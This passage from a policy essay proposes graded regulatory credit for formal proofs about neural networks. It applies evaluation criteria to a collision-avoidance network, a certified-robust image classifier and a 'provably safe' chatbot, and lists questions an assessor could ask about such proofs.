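The comparison with privacy fits updates least well, because a privacy guarantee weakens with use, while a safety proof stops applying when the product changes. The draft also covers whether an organization needs to collect the data at all. A safety regulator could similarly ask whether a product needs a neural network.

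Neither list sets a passing threshold that applies to every case. NIST scientist Gary Howarth says there is "no simple answer" to how an organization should balance privacy with usefulness. Near and Darais expect a future standard to define several levels of protection, and they want certification to help people who cannot judge the mathematics themselves.

### Four grades of credit

Safety authorities could also use levels. Four would be enough to separate the decisions they have to make:

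| Grade | What the authority accepts | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | The proof does not count | – |
| Supporting evidence | The proof counts alongside the usual tests, and the developer may not drop any of them | A property traced to a hazard, a statement of the covered inputs, and accurate public wording |
| Replacement of a named test | The developer may skip one listed test | All eight criteria, for everything the test would have shown |
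| Main evidence for a named hazard | The argument about one hazard rests mostly on the proof | All eight criteria, coverage of nearly all the risk from that hazard, and realistic tests of the finished component |

The credit applies to one version of the product and one test or hazard. It does not protect the manufacturer from lawsuits; that protection would require a safe harbor.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to skip a test in which technicians enter 500 dangerous doses and check that the pump limits each one. A proof can replace the part of the test that concerns the network. But the technicians also find out whether the keypad registers every digit and whether the motor stops on time, so the manufacturer may skip the test only if it checks those functions another way.

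For the highest grade, coverage matters as much as certainty. Suppose an authority wants to cut the risk of overdoses ordered by the network to a tenth. If 12% of that risk comes from patients above 100 kg, a perfect proof for everyone else is not enough, because that 12% remains. If the pump refuses to dose heavier patients automatically, the proof can cover every automatic dose, and it meets the target as long as the chance that the proof does not apply is at most 10%. Nurses would have to dose the heavier patients by hand, and the authority would have to assess that risk separately.

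### Three claims compared

The table applies the criteria to the Safety Net for aircraft turns, to an image classifier with certified robustness, and to an imaginary chatbot advertised as "provably safe".

| Criterion | Collision-avoidance network checked against its tables | Image classifier with certified robustness | "Provably safe" chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named hazard | Yes: the network gives different advice from the table | Property stated, but no hazard | No property stated |
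| Covered inputs | Every grid point; share of real flights unknown | Small changes to certain images; share of real images unknown | Not stated |
| Deployed product | Checked on a workstation, not an aircraft computer | Proof usually assumes exact arithmetic | No proof to compare with the product |
| Evidence for assumptions | Still needed for the tables and for rounding between grid points | Still needed to show that the limit matches a real disturbance | No assumptions stated |
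| Independent check | Possible, since the code and data are public | Possible with access to the weights | Impossible |
| Remaining risk | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Updates | Easy to repeat the check | Possible to repeat the proof | No proof to repeat |
| Public wording | Accurate except for one sentence | Accurate only if it states the limit | Misleading |
| **Grade** | **Supporting evidence, after a correction** | **None without a named hazard** | **None** |

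The collision-avoidance study covers a small part of real flying conditions. Christensen and colleagues fixed the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the standard for the real system covers speeds up to 600 knots. Their tables stop at a distance of 56,000 feet, compared with about 85,000 feet for head-on encounters in the standard. They present the results as a demonstration of the method. But in one sentence they promise "accurate outputs across real-world applications", and an applicant for credit would have to remove that claim.

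A developer could raise the grade by running the complete check on the aircraft's own computer and meeting the remaining criteria. The developer could then ask to skip any test that compares the network with the table on a random sample of grid points. Covering real speeds and distances would take longer but looks feasible. At the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation, checking the roughly 1.2 billion points for one full-scale network would take less than seven hours, although a larger network would take longer.

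The image classifier's grade depends on its use. A limit of 2/255 on changes to each color value may not correspond to any hazard for a camera that reads road signs, but it might for software that detects manipulated pictures. *SoK* points out that attackers can probe such detectors, and that verification, unlike a test score, can show whether any input in a declared set changes the verdict. Someone who spreads fake pictures can edit every color value, so the developer could name the hazard as "a slightly altered fake passes as genuine". If the developer also states clearly which images the proof covers, the claim could count as supporting evidence. It could not replace tests with larger changes, which the same attacker can make.

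The chatbot's seller could earn credit only for a different claim. For example, a proof that a small program blocks every email to an unapproved address could replace tests that try to send such emails. The seller would also have to meet the other criteria and stop advertising the chatbot as "provably safe".

### Questions for a judge or an assessor

A judge or an assessor can learn a lot about a proof without reading it. These questions need no mathematics:

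1. Which accident does the proof rule out? Please answer without using the word "safe".
2. How could the product still hurt someone even if the proof is correct?
3. Did every condition of the proof hold for this patient, vehicle or flight?
4. How do you know that the product contains the version you proved?
5. Who else has checked the proof, and did they use a different program?
6. What does the product do when one of the assumptions fails?
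7. Which tests did you skip because of the proof, and what else would they have shown?
8. Which properties did you try to prove without success?

An expert who cannot answer the second question has probably not compared the proof with a list of hazards. The last question may be the most revealing, but the answer should be interpreted carefully. A timeout does not mean the verifier found a defect, but if it did find a dangerous dose, the company should be able to show what it did next.

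### Would the criteria be fair and workable?

Proofs need closer examination than ordinary tests in two respects, although developers could object that authorities do not ask this much of tests. A test of the finished pump automatically includes its weights, chip and motor, and a false assumption may show up as a failure. With a proof, the developer has to show separately that the model matches the product and that the assumptions hold.

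The other criteria are just as reasonable for tests. A test result also depends on which patients the developer chose, may no longer apply after retraining, and can mislead buyers in an advertisement. For both proofs and tests, an authority should therefore ask for a named hazard, a described population, an estimate of the remaining risk, a new test after each relevant update, and accurate wording. Developers whose proofs fall short can still use the usual tests, so they are no worse off than if they had no proof.

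Cost is a more serious concern for small firms, though computing is only part of it. Christensen and colleagues trained their networks on one workstation with a consumer graphics card, in about 77 hours for turns and 269 hours for climbs and descents, and published their code. A small firm could afford that. It may find it harder to pay for specialists to write the specification, measurements to support the assumptions and an independent laboratory. A manufacturer of a high-risk product needs many of the measurements anyway, but a large company with its own verification team would still earn credit more easily, and could then skip tests that smaller competitors have to run. Authorities could reduce this advantage by providing a free certificate checker and publishing specifications they have accepted, so that the next pump maker can build on them.

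Any checklist can also become a formality. A developer might report that the pump has a monitor without showing that the monitor ever raises an alarm. Assessors can guard against this by trying to make the evidence fail. *When Certificates Fail* recommends negative controls, tests in which a sound method should find nothing. For a proof, an assessor could secretly change the weights so that the network orders an overdose, then ask the developer to repeat the whole procedure. If the result is still "proved", the procedure does not work.
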